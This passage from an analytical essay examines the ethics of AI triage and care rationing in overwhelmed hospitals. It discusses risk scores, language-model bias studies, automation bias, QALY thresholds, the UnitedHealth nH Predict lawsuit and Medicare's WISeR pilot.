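Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues also argue that SERP's errors would do little harm because a nurse makes the final decision, and that the score is unlikely to add errors to those that already occur. This is the weakest part of their case, because SERP can only help by changing what nurses decide. If nurses nearly always overrule it, it does little harm but also little good. If they often follow it, they will sometimes move down a patient they had rated correctly, because the score can miss serious cases, such as a man with an internal bleed who gets 16 points, well below the cut-off.

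They sensibly propose comparing the number of high-risk patients who go without care before and after SERP is introduced. A rise would suggest that the score is wrongly ruling out people whom treatment could have saved, a harm that would otherwise go unnoticed.

SERP may also be less useful in a sudden disaster than in a busy week. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues say that the extra questions it needs, such as whether the patient has had cancer, take less than five minutes. Even at one minute per patient, 400 casualties would take up nearly seven hours of nurses' time. A hospital with linked records could fill in the answers automatically, but not for an unconscious patient whom staff cannot identify.

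### When bad care is worse than none

The comparative argument does not imply that any help is better than none. Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), who generally favour medical AI, accept in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* that poor care may be worse than none, because it can lead to a wrong diagnosis or a harmful treatment.

A triage tool prescribes nothing, but it can do harm by reassuring someone who would otherwise have gone to hospital. Suppose that, of 100 people at home with a dangerous asthma attack, 70 would go to hospital if they had no advice. If a chatbot sends 60 of the 100 and the other 40 stay at home because of what it told them, ten more people are in danger than if it did not exist. A tool used at home should therefore be compared with what frightened people do without it, which is often quite sensible. This objection is much weaker for a tool that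 ranks people already in the waiting room, because a low rating there doesn't send anyone home.

The tool can also be better than the baseline for most patients and worse for some. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, discuss Google's DermAssist, an app that assesses skin conditions. Only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train its model came from people with the darkest type of skin. If such an app helped light-skinned patients but harmed dark-skinned ones, they argue, the developers should offer it only to the patients it helps, since people would die of melanoma if everybody had to wait. The developers should also tell the other patients why they are excluded, give them additional services, and urgently collect the missing data.

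Using a tool only for groups with enough evidence is a good rule for a skin app, because it leaves the excluded group no worse off than before. But in triage, everyone shares the same queue. If a hospital used software for adults and left children to the nurses because there is far less evidence about children, each false alarm among the adults could still push a child back. Selective use is fair to the excluded patients only if nurses give them the time the software saves.

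### A permanent second tier

The phrase "better than nothing" is reassuring in the first week of a disaster but much less so in the tenth year of a shortage. The worry is that poorer patients will get software while richer ones get clinicians, and that having the software will make this look acceptable.

McCoy, Bihorac and colleagues (2025), in *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI*, make the strongest case for this objection. They draw on the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer, who held that good care requires staff, stuff, space, systems and support. A program that perfectly predicts sepsis is useless in a clinic without antibiotics, and more than half of the health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity. Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease did very well in early tests but failed in Thai clinics, partly because of poor lighting and internet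 connections. McCoy and colleagues conclude that health systems that struggle with basic staffing should spend on their workforce before AI, and that investing in AI first may do more harm than good.

The strength of the argument that the money should go to doctors instead depends on what the tool costs. At Penda, running the language model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Those figures leave out the computers, the record system and the training, but saving four cents per patient would not give Kenya enough doctors. The argument is much stronger for tools that need new servers or scanners.

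The political version of the objection is harder to answer, because using the tool can worsen the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a government introduces AI triage in rural clinics that have one nurse each, and the tool does better than an overloaded nurse. Since the clinics now seem to cope, the government stops posting nurses to them. A few years later some clinics have no nurse, and the tool passes the comparative test even more easily because there is no one else to do triage. At every step the tool is better than what would happen without it, but patients end up worse off than if the government had kept posting nurses.

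The baseline for judging the tool should change over time. Prince and colleagues argue that the minimum standard of care that governments owe their people rises as better care becomes feasible and affordable, and that governments that can't yet meet it must work towards doing so. As they put it, "present infeasibility is not an excuse". On this view, the comparison with no care justifies the tool this year, but next year's comparison has to include the nurses the government could have trained in the meantime. It would still be wrong to withdraw a useful tool simply because it is second-rate, as patients would get less care and no nurse would arrive any sooner.

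A second tier can also disappear. Babylon filed for bankruptcy in August 2023 and its Rwandan service, babyl, stopped, although it had begun with a ten-year government agreement and reached 450 of the country's 510 primary care facilities. Furere and colleagues blame poor integration with health centres and weak financing, among other things, but they finished their interviews seven months before the closure, so the interviews are better evidence of the service's weaknesses than of why it ended. A country that lets its clinics run down because a company's software is filling the gap may end up without adequate clinics or the software.

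### Urgency and untested tools

The claim that the tool does less harm than the baseline needs evidence, but in an emergency people are tempted to assume it is true. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers quickly produced many AI models to predict how patients would fare. Ashour and colleagues note that a later appraisal of these models found poor reporting, a high risk of bias and little testing on patients from elsewhere. A hospital that adopted one in March 2020 could truthfully say it had no time to check the model, but it lacked the evidence to say that the model was better than its doctors.

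Triage tools in general practice have a similar gap. Babyl handled millions of consultations, but none of the four prospective studies that Alamoudi and colleagues found comes from Rwanda or any other low- or middle-income country. None of the four checked whether accuracy differed between social groups. One tested a Covid-19 self-triage tool at nine American practices during the pandemic. The tool recommended emergency care for 14 of the 16 patients who went to an emergency department within 48 hours. That is encouraging, but with so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 62%.

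How much testing we can reasonably ask for depends on how long the emergency lasts. Penda's trial enrolled its patients in twelve weeks, and an independent board reviewed safety after the first thousand. A shortage of doctors that has lasted for decades leaves time for a trial like that, so it doesn't justify using an untested tool. After an earthquake there is no time for one, so a hospital that plans to rely on software then has to test it beforehand, on ordinary patients, while its nurses can still catch the mistakes.

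## The case against: why tools can fail when hospitals are overwhelmed

Tests on ordinary patients, with nurses who have time to catch a tool's mistakes, may not show how it performs in an emergency, when the patients are different and nurses lack that time. An emergency can also hide the tool's errors, concentrate them in certain groups, and leave patients with nobody to complain to. Of these five problems, biased errors have the strongest evidence, while the evidence that nurses fail to catch mistakes is surprisingly thin.

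### Unfamiliar patients

Researchers fit a risk model to past patients, so its estimates depend on how common each illness was among them. Suppose that on a normal day 1 in 50 people who come in with stomach pain is bleeding internally (odds of 1 to 49), and that a slightly fast pulse doubles the odds. A man with both signs has odds of 2 to 49, or a probability of about 4%. This is below the program's 5% threshold for urgent care, so it puts him at level 4.

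After an earthquake, perhaps 1 in 5 people with stomach pain is bleeding, which is odds of 1 to 4. The man's fast pulse doubles those odds to 2 to 4, so his real probability of bleeding is 33%. The program still gives 4% because none of its inputs reflects the earthquake.

Staff could correct this for patients with stomach pain by lowering the threshold from 5% to about 0.4%. But they would need to know the new frequency, which they only find out by examining the first casualties. The correction also assumes that a fast pulse means the same as before, which may not be true for frightened people who have just run from a building.

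During the Covid-19 pandemic, the mix of emergency patients changed, and symptoms and temperature readings could mislead. According to Wu and Kong (2023), in *COVID-19 pandemic*, American emergency visits fell by 23% for heart attacks and 20% for strokes between March and May 2020, probably in part because people with milder symptoms stayed away. Apart from fever and loss of smell or taste, a patient's history and examination did little to separate Covid-19 from flu. Infrared thermometers at hospital entrances could miss a fever, especially in people who had just come in from the cold, so a model that used temperature might have received a normal reading for a feverish patient. Developers built prediction models during the pandemic, but reviewers later found that they had seldom tested them on patients from elsewhere, so it was usually unclear whether a model would work in another city or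 a later wave.

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* describes a test of how several methods perform when the hospital changes. The methods drew on data from 689 patients at one Korean hospital, then rated 580 patients at another.

| Method | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a standard statistical model) | 42.5% | 12.1% |
| XGBoost (a model built from decision trees) | 57.0% | 7.9% |
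| Language model, instructions only | 12.8% | 35.2% |
| Language model shown 40 similar past cases | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The two conventional models did very badly, although both hospitals were urban teaching hospitals and nothing unusual was happening. The small number of patients is probably part of the reason. With 10,000 American records and no change of hospital, the same two methods rated 23.7% and 22.8% of patients too low. In Korea, the language models undertriaged far fewer people but overtriaged more, and overtriage does most harm in a full department. On the American records, GPT-4o also rarely assigned level 1, which does little harm on a quiet day but would matter a great deal in a disaster.

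Today's tools are not necessarily as fragile as those of 2020, but Ashour and colleagues found that tests in other hospitals are still rare.

The best reply is that people also struggle with unfamiliar patients. Wu and Kong describe how hospitals short of staff during the pandemic hired nurses with little triage experience, who overestimated the urgency of some patients and underestimated that of others. A slightly outdated model might well do better than a nurse in her first week. But a nurse who has seen internal bleeding in three people from the same collapsed building will suspect it in the fourth. In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied software in Shanghai that did not update its rules at the triage desk, so it would give the fourth patient the same estimate as the first. The objection is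 therefore strongest in the first hours of a sudden disaster, and weaker by the third month of a pandemic, when developers have had time to refit the model.

### The human check under load

Most defences of AI triage rely on a nurse who can overrule the program. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken that defence. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues note that it can develop because a tool has worked well, since people stop looking for errors they rarely find. They also describe technology bias, the opposite tendency to distrust a tool because it is new.

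They treat both as well documented, but little of the evidence comes from triage. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (2025), a review of 27 papers, lists overreliance among the main worries. Its search, through July 2025, found no prospective clinical study of AI triage. The warning was reasonable, but nobody in that literature had watched triage nurses use such a tool and counted how often they accepted a bad recommendation.

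Later studies of software that advises clinicians but leaves the decision to them don't show an obvious collapse in judgement. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, grades the study by Taylor and colleagues as good evidence that nurses identified critically ill patients more accurately with the tool. However, nurses who accepted every recommendation from an accurate program would also have improved, so the result doesn't show whether they were checking its advice. In the Penda trial in Nairobi, clinical officers relied on the program too little, fully following its most serious warnings only about a fifth of the time. Neither study took place in a disaster.

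Nurses' checks on the program would probably weaken in an overwhelmed hospital. The earthquake hospital's six nurses together have 1,080 working minutes in three hours. If they check the program's rating for each of the 400 casualties, they have 2.7 minutes per person, but a proper examination takes five. In most cases they would just read the rating and agree with it.

They could use the time better by examining only the patients the program would keep waiting. In the hospitals that Taylor and colleagues studied, about 35% of patients were rated level 4 or 5 after the tool arrived. At that rate, about 140 of the 400 casualties would be rated level 4 or 5. Examining them would take 700 minutes, leaving time for 76 of the patients at level 3. The man with the internal bleed would get his five-minute examination. The plan works as long as the program gives a low rating to no more than 216 casualties.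 With two nurses, the limit falls to 72.

Fear of blame may also discourage nurses from disagreeing with a triage program. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals that used the same program. It recommended a level, and the nurse could override it but remained responsible for the decision. Nurses who felt able to question or override the program without being blamed had more favourable attitudes towards using it. The survey measured attitudes and intentions, not how often these nurses overrode the program or whether they were right to. Still, nurses have an incentive to follow the program, because a nurse who follows it and is wrong can point to the recommendation, while one who overrides it and is wrong has to defend the decision alone. Disagreeing also takes time, which a nurse doesn't have when forty people are waiting.

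Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues consider removing the problem by making the score's adjustments compulsory, but reject this because it would override clinical judgement and change how nurses work. In an overwhelmed hospital, though, the nurse's judgement may already be a formality. A hospital planning for emergencies should therefore ask whether the tool would be acceptable if nurses agreed with it every time. If not, the hospital is relying on a check by nurses that will probably be missing.

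### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a tool predicts that 100 patients will die even if they get a ventilator. The hospital gives its ventilators to other people, and all 100 die. All 100 predictions appear correct in the records, although 30 of the patients would have survived on a ventilator.

A far worse tool would produce records that look just as good. The table compares three tools that each select 100 patients, none of whom can live without a ventilator.

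| Would have survived on a ventilator | Predictions that come true if all 100 get one | Predictions that come true if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 |

If a triage tool predicts that certain patients will die, and they die because they are refused treatment, its predictions appear correct even if treatment would have saved them. A tool that picked patients at random would also appear perfectly accurate if everyone it picked died after being refused treatment. If developers later refit the model on these records, it will treat similar patients as certain to die, and the error will be harder to remove.

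Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues point out that errors in the other direction, where a tool wrongly rates a patient as low risk, tend to come to light because the patient gets worse and staff notice. In an overwhelmed waiting room they may notice too late, but the death at least shows that the rating was wrong. There is no such sign when the tool wrongly writes a patient off.

This problem arises only where a high predicted risk leads to less treatment. SERP, the Singapore score, normally moves high-risk patients up the queue, so its errors aren't self-fulfilling. A hospital that used it in a crisis to decide who was too ill for intensive care would face the problem, despite the score's good results in ordinary use.

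Human predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues make this point about Singapore's existing triage scale, which affects what happens to patients by directing them to different care. A doctor who decides that a patient is beyond saving will also usually turn out to be right, because the patient then goes without treatment. But doctors disagree, so some patients whom one doctor would refuse get a ventilator from another. Some of those patients survive, and somebody may notice the mistake. When every hospital in a region uses the same tool with the same cut-off, the patients it rules out are refused a ventilator at all of them, and nobody learns whether they would have survived with one.

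A hospital could create the missing evidence by giving ventilators to ten of the 100 patients, chosen by lottery. If each has a 30% chance of surviving on a ventilator, the chance that at least one of the ten survives is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But if the ventilators would otherwise have gone to people with a 60% chance, three fewer people would survive on average.

Testing a triage tool where ventilators are plentiful causes no deaths. Hermsen and colleagues used records from hospitals that never ran out of ventilators to measure how badly SOFA predicted deaths. Planners can test any tool this way before a crisis, unless the crisis is a new disease.

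### Errors that fall on the same people

A tool that made its mistakes at random would spread the harm thinly. There is now good evidence that language models don't.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment with emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston. The researchers paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, but only one in each pair later deteriorated. They asked three open-source language models which patient should go first. With neutral clinical information, all three picked the right patient at rates well above chance. They then added details to the records, such as a psychiatric history or frequent visits to emergency departments, and asked the models again.

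Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, gives the figures, which come from 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of added detail:

- Describing a patient as a frequent visitor did harm with every model and at both hospitals. It turned the model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons.
- A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%.
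- Stigmatising wording did more damage than neutral wording every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.
- Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

The wording result is a little less clear-cut than it sounds, because the phrases differ in medical content as well as stigma. UT Southwestern's examples contrast "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months", and a patient treated for opioid addiction with one who used heroin that same day, which a doctor would want to know. The frequent-visitor result is harder to dismiss, since the researchers knew which patient had actually got worse.

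These errors add up for patients who visit often. Suppose a woman with a chronic illness goes to the emergency department 17 times in a year, and four of those visits are real emergencies. If the label wrongly puts her behind a comparable patient 9.4% of the time, the chance of this happening at least once in the four emergencies is 1 − 0.906⁴, or about one in three. This estimate uses the worst figure in the study and treats the visits as independent. But it also compares her with only one other patient each time, and a full waiting room would have many.

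Findings on race and sex are less consistent. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, took real emergency records and changed only the patient's sex and race. The fuller 2026 version, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, used 2,280 altered profiles and seven language models. Five models changed their ratings to a statistically significant degree, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini did not. The largest gap was in GPT-4o-mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men with identical symptoms 3.05. Telling the model to reason step by step shrank this gap by about two thirds.

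White men came last, or tied for last, in only three of the seven models, although Lee and colleagues write that they were the lowest priority across all of them. The pattern still runs against the usual disparities in American medicine, and Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for those disparities. The models are also old by now.

A newer experiment found a more uniform effect. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports that Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang gave emergency cases to 20 teams of language models, built from five models and four ways of passing messages between them. In 57 of 60 runs, the team rated a Black patient as more urgent than an otherwise identical patient, and in the other three there was no difference. Each model could pass the usual checks on accuracy and group averages while the team still treated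 patients differently because of one word.

This may be compatible with the finding that race caused no consistent harm. The UT Southwestern team counted a change as harmful when the patient who later deteriorated lost priority, so a label that raised a patient's priority would hardly affect their figures. It would still push someone else back in the waiting room.

Tired nurses are biased too, which is a strong reply to the objection that language models are biased. The Kaiser Permanente audit found that Black patients were rated too low more often than white patients, with no language model involved. Language models may already be less biased than nurses, but Lee and colleagues tested only the models and not the staff who first rated the patients, so their study can't settle the question. A hospital can also test a model on thousands of paired cases before using it on patients, correct what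 it finds and test again, which it can't do with a nurse.

Human review catches errors that look odd to the reviewer, so it is a weaker safeguard when the program and the nurse share a prejudice. For example, if a staff member writes "frequent flyer" in the record, the program may lower the patient's priority because of it, and the nurse who checks the rating may see the same phrase and agree. Deleting sensitive details isn't a complete solution, because sex, drug use and psychiatric history sometimes matter medically.

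### Consent, appeal and blame

Patients in an emergency can't give meaningful consent to a program that ranks them. Some are unconscious, the rest have no time to learn how it works, and refusing wouldn't take anyone out of the queue. But hardly any patients consent to triage by a nurse either, so if a lack of consent ruled out AI triage, it would rule out all triage.

Losing the chance to appeal is more serious. A patient who feels worse can ask a nurse to look at him again. The review of 27 papers reports that patients worry about being unable to ask questions or get an explanation when AI is involved. In an overwhelmed hospital, that worry applies to everyone waiting. Suppose the earthquake hospital has 184 people waiting and wants to check each of them for one minute every half hour. That is 184 minutes of work in every 30, which would take all six nurses and leave nobody to triage new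 arrivals. Volunteers could do some of the checks, since spotting that somebody has turned grey takes little training.

Rigid rules can prevent patients from appealing a triage decision even when no software is involved. Wu and Kong report that during the pandemic a hospital in Xi'an refused to admit a man with angina because he came from an area with a raised infection risk, and that he died. They describe triage nurses who could not adapt the rules and feared punishment if they tried. A program that nurses may not overrule would recreate that situation for every patient it ranks.

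When something goes wrong, the nurse is likely to take the blame. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) calls this the "moral crumple zone", because blame tends to land on the operator closest to the system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Longo adds that operators can remain formally responsible after they have lost any practical chance to interrupt the system or disagree with it. A Shanghai triage nurse with two minutes per patient would be in that position.

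In both invented hospitals, the record would show that a nurse accepted level 4 for a man with an internal bleed, but not who set the threshold at 5% or, at the cost-cutting hospital, who cut the number of nurses per shift from six to two.

Responsibility in hospitals was often unclear even before AI. A hospital can easily remove some of the uncertainty by writing down in advance who chose the tool, who set its thresholds and who decided the staffing. The developer's share of responsibility is harder to settle. According to the review of 27 papers, developers may escape liability by warning that their product can make errors. The remedies it lists include shared accountability for everyone involved and a compensation fund that they would pay into.

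### Old risks on a larger scale

Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues deny that AI is an exceptional danger, and they are right about most of the problems above. Each of these problems also occurs when people do triage, and in some cases may be worse there.

A triage program's errors are more concentrated in particular kinds of cases than nurses' errors are. Suppose a program misses every slow internal bleed, while nurses miss 30% of them. If one patient in 1,000 has such a bleed, then in 10,000 ordinary visits the program misses ten and the nurses miss three. A hospital could reasonably accept those seven extra misses if the program avoids 25 other misses that nurses would make.

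Suppose that 20 of the 400 earthquake casualties have a slow bleed. The program misses all 20, while the six nurses would catch seven or eight, even though they examine only 216 people. Disasters produce many similar patients at once, so a type of injury that the program misses, but that hardly affected its average performance before, can become its main failing within an hour. Nurses also miss some types of injury, but six nurses rarely all miss the same one.

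Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues also defend SERP as a simple score that a nurse can read, and this simplicity avoids some of the failures. Its six inputs can't include a phrase like "frequent flyer". A nurse can see that it leaves out injuries and disregard it after an earthquake, whereas nobody can see what a language model misses in the same way.

Even when staff can see what goes into a triage score, its weights can be wrong for their patients. Doctors could add up a SOFA score by hand throughout the pandemic, but doing so didn't show them that the score overestimated Black patients' risk of death.

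## When limiting care to save money can be justified

Many of the failures in an overwhelmed hospital would do less harm if more nurses were there to check the software. But every health budget is finite, and money spent on another nurse can't be spent on hip operations. If it were always wrong to limit useful care to save money, the earthquake hospital would have been at fault the day before the earthquake for having six triage nurses on a shift when a seventh would have caught a few more patients.

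### The price of a year in good health

Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, to compare the benefits of spending on different things, such as a nurse or a hip operation. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction, which researchers usually derive from surveys of how people value different states of health. Suppose a patient would live two more years at 0.6 with current treatment and five years at 0.7 with a new drug. The drug gains 5 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 2.3 QALYs. If it costs £69,000 more than current treatment, it costs £30,000 per QALY gained.

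The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses this figure to advise which new medicines the National Health Service in England should pay for. In April 2026, NICE raised its standard range from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000 (NICE, 2026), though it can accept £100,000 to £300,000 for very rare diseases. NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the higher range to add three to five.

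The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that the government chose the new range as part of a trade deal with the United States. The blog occamresearch, in *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer*, raises the serious objection that there was no evidence-led review beforehand of what other patients would lose. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the health service gains a QALY for roughly £13,000 when it spends a little more on its existing services. If that is still about right, £350,000 spent on a drug at the top of the new range gains 10 QALYs, while the same money would have gained about 27 elsewhere. NICE (2026) holds that elected ministers should decide overall spending in a tax-funded service. That is reasonable, but other patients will lose care unless ministers also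 raise the budget by enough to cover the extra medicines.

QALYs also raise a fairness problem. Suppose a £500,000 treatment would give each of two people 20 more years, one in full health and one with a permanent disability weighted at 0.6. The treatment costs £25,000 per QALY for the first and about £41,700 for the second, although both would die without it. NICE appraises treatments for groups of patients, not individuals, which reduces the problem, but it remains for conditions that mostly affect disabled people. Partly for this reason, American law has since 2010 barred Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage.

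### How many triage nurses to pay for

NICE uses its range to appraise medicines and other technologies, not staffing, but the range can serve as a benchmark for the cost-cutting hospital. Suppose the hospital sees 200 emergency patients a day. Adding one triage nurse to every shift, day and night, takes about five full-time posts, which cost £300,000 a year at £60,000 each. Suppose also that each death prevented gains 5 QALYs, and that each extra nurse prevents fewer deaths than the one before.

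| Nurse added to each shift | Deaths prevented a year | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 6 | 30 | £10,000 |
| Fourth | 3 | 15 | £20,000 |
| Fifth | 2 | 10 | £30,000 |
| Sixth | 1 | 5 | £60,000 |

The sixth nurse is poor value on these invented figures. If a hospital went from six nurses to five and spent the £300,000 it saved on something that gains a QALY for £20,000, it would lose 5 QALYs and gain 15. One more person would die each year, but the cut would still be defensible. The fifth nurse's cost per QALY falls within NICE's range, so reasonable managers could disagree. The York estimate implies that the hospital should stop at three, and neither measure would justify stopping at two.

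The table leaves out pain and worry in the waiting room, which would add little. If the third nurse shortened each of the year's 73,000 waits by an hour, and waiting lowered quality of life by 0.3, the gain would be 73,000 × 0.3 ÷ 8,760 (the hours in a year), or 2.5 QALYs, equivalent to half a prevented death. People who think this undervalues 73,000 hours of waiting in pain disagree with how QALYs add up small harms, and they may well be right.

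A good triage program reduces the benefit of extra nurses. If it caught half of the patients whom they would have saved, each nurse would cost twice as much per QALY, and by NICE's range the hospital should stop at three. This is the best argument for replacing some nurses with software, but it requires evidence that the program catches those patients. A single hospital can't detect a difference of a few deaths a year in its own records, so a manager who wants the cut can assume that the sixth nurse saves nobody, and it would be hard to prove otherwise.

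### Four conditions for a fair limit

People disagree about whether to save the most lives, save the most years or help the worst off, so a calculation can't settle which limits are fair. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued in the late 1990s that people who disagree about principles may still agree on a fair process. Their framework, accountability for reasonableness, sets four conditions for such a process.

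Relevance means that limits on care must rest on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet patients' needs within a budget. A program's 5% threshold for urgent surgery can meet this condition, because a lower threshold would send more people with harmless stomach pain ahead of others. Lowering a patient's priority because of the label "frequent visitor" does not meet it, since that label led language models to pass over patients who later got worse. The condition also applies to the decision to use the program at all. Receiving four hundred casualties in three hours is a relevant reason to use it, but waiting patients have no reason to accept a higher operating margin as a justification unless the margin pays for something patients need.

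Publicity means that the people a limit affects can find out what it is and why it exists. SERP, the Singapore risk score, does well on publicity because anyone can look up its points. A language model's rule isn't written down, so a hospital can publish only how the model did on test cases and which errors the hospital decided to tolerate. Patients who know the rules might exaggerate their symptoms, but they can already do that with a nurse.

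The revision condition requires a way to challenge individual decisions and a willingness to change the limit when better evidence appears. An insurer can take days over an appeal, but an appeal in a waiting room has to work within minutes. In practice, a nurse with the authority to change the patient's level has to reassess them, and two nurses on a shift will rarely have time to do this. Changing the limit is much easier. The hospital could review the case of every level 4 patient who died and move its thresholds if they were the cause.

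Enforcement means somebody makes sure the hospital meets the other three conditions. The manager who bought the program and cut the nurses is a poor choice for this job.

This account depends mostly on the relevance condition, which depends on who counts as fair-minded. A hospital could also meet all four conditions and still choose a rule that saves fewer people than another would. Even so, the conditions help identify limits that nobody has defended, because a hospital can't give public reasons for a limit it doesn't admit to having.

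### Limits without a refusal

Hospitals and insurers often limit care without refusing any patient outright. Rudolf Klein's forms of rationing include delay, dilution, deterrence and deflection, which all work this way. Deflection, which sends patients elsewhere, can also shift the cost to another budget or to the family.

Deterrence, through forms, phone queues and repeated requests, is the easiest to see in figures. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that in 2023 insurers in Medicare Advantage, the branch of Medicare that private insurers run, denied 3.2 million requests for approval of care. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of the denials, and won more than 80% of the appeals, so appeals reversed about one in ten denials (0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096). The share of wrong denials is probably higher, since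 some people with a good case never appeal. But we can't assume that 80% of all denials were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

The sociologist David Mechanic defended quiet rationing in the 1990s. He argued that explicit rules are rigid and provoke political fights that well-organised patient groups tend to win, while doctors with discretion can adapt to the person in front of them. The argument has some merit, since a waiting list does let a surgeon move a patient forward who is getting worse. But it assumes that doctors use their discretion to benefit patients as a whole, and a paperwork barrier doesn't involve that kind of discretion. It selects people by their stamina, which usually puts the sickest at a disadvantage.

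### Rationing at the bedside

The physician Norman Levinsky argued in *The Doctor's Master* (1984) that even if somebody has to limit care openly, it shouldn't be the patient's own doctor. He compared the doctor to a defence lawyer, who must do everything proper for the client however much the trial costs the public. In his view, society may limit what doctors have available, but a doctor shouldn't decide to hold back something useful to save society money. Marcia Angell, later editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, called a doctor who serves both the patient and somebody else's budget a "double agent".

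Peter Ubel, also a physician, has argued the opposite, most fully in *Pricing Life* (2000). Suppose a new drug costs £100 more than the old one and helps one extra patient in 10,000. Prescribing it to everyone would cost an extra £1 million for each additional patient helped. No committee can write a rule for every such choice, and doctors know which patients would benefit more than average. If doctors never consider cost, people who know less about the patient will set the limits.

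The two sides are partly arguing about different acts. Susan Goold and Peter Ubel proposed in 1997 that bedside rationing occurs only if a doctor withholds something that is in the patient's best interests, does so mainly for someone else's financial benefit, and controls whether the patient gets it. A triage nurse who gives a patient two minutes because forty others are waiting doesn't meet this definition, since her managers control the number of nurses and she doesn't.

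Ubel seems right that doctors can't avoid weighing costs in small matters. Levinsky's worry is much stronger when the doctor or the employer keeps the savings, because patients then can't tell whether "you don't need this" is a medical opinion. Software could in principle ease the conflict by applying a public limit while the doctor argues for the patient.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, the family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate and another family sued UnitedHealth Group in November 2023.

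The case concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth let these estimates replace doctors' judgement and ended cover too early. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports the defendants' position that the program only supports care planning and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary under Medicare's guidance. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that it didn't cover Lokken's care after the denial but denies nearly all the other substantive allegations.

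Potter traces the widely reported "90% error rate" of nH Predict to the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. The figure is evidence that UnitedHealth wrongly denied some people, but it doesn't measure the program's accuracy.

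Potter reports a more troubling target. NaviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If the goal applied to each patient, a 20-day stay could run over by less than five hours. If it applied to the average of many patients, staff had more room, but they still had a reason to agree with the program. Even an unbiased forecast of the typical stay becomes a limit on care when employees have to match it, and it will be too short for patients who heal slowly. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong, or that the program rather than the target caused them.

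The court has dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that every member overpaid, since the policy was worth less without the promised review. This is close to Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition. An insurer may limit care, but members should know how before they buy.

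No court has decided whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong, and the judge has not certified the case as a class action. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents, some from as far back as 2017, including projected savings, staff pay and staff performance reviews. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the class action motion and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because on 1 September the judge extended an earlier deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest. The judge also let UnitedHealth add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

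### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional, government-run Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must either seek advance approval for services such as steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators, or face a review before Medicare pays. Private technology companies handle the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) encourages them to use AI.

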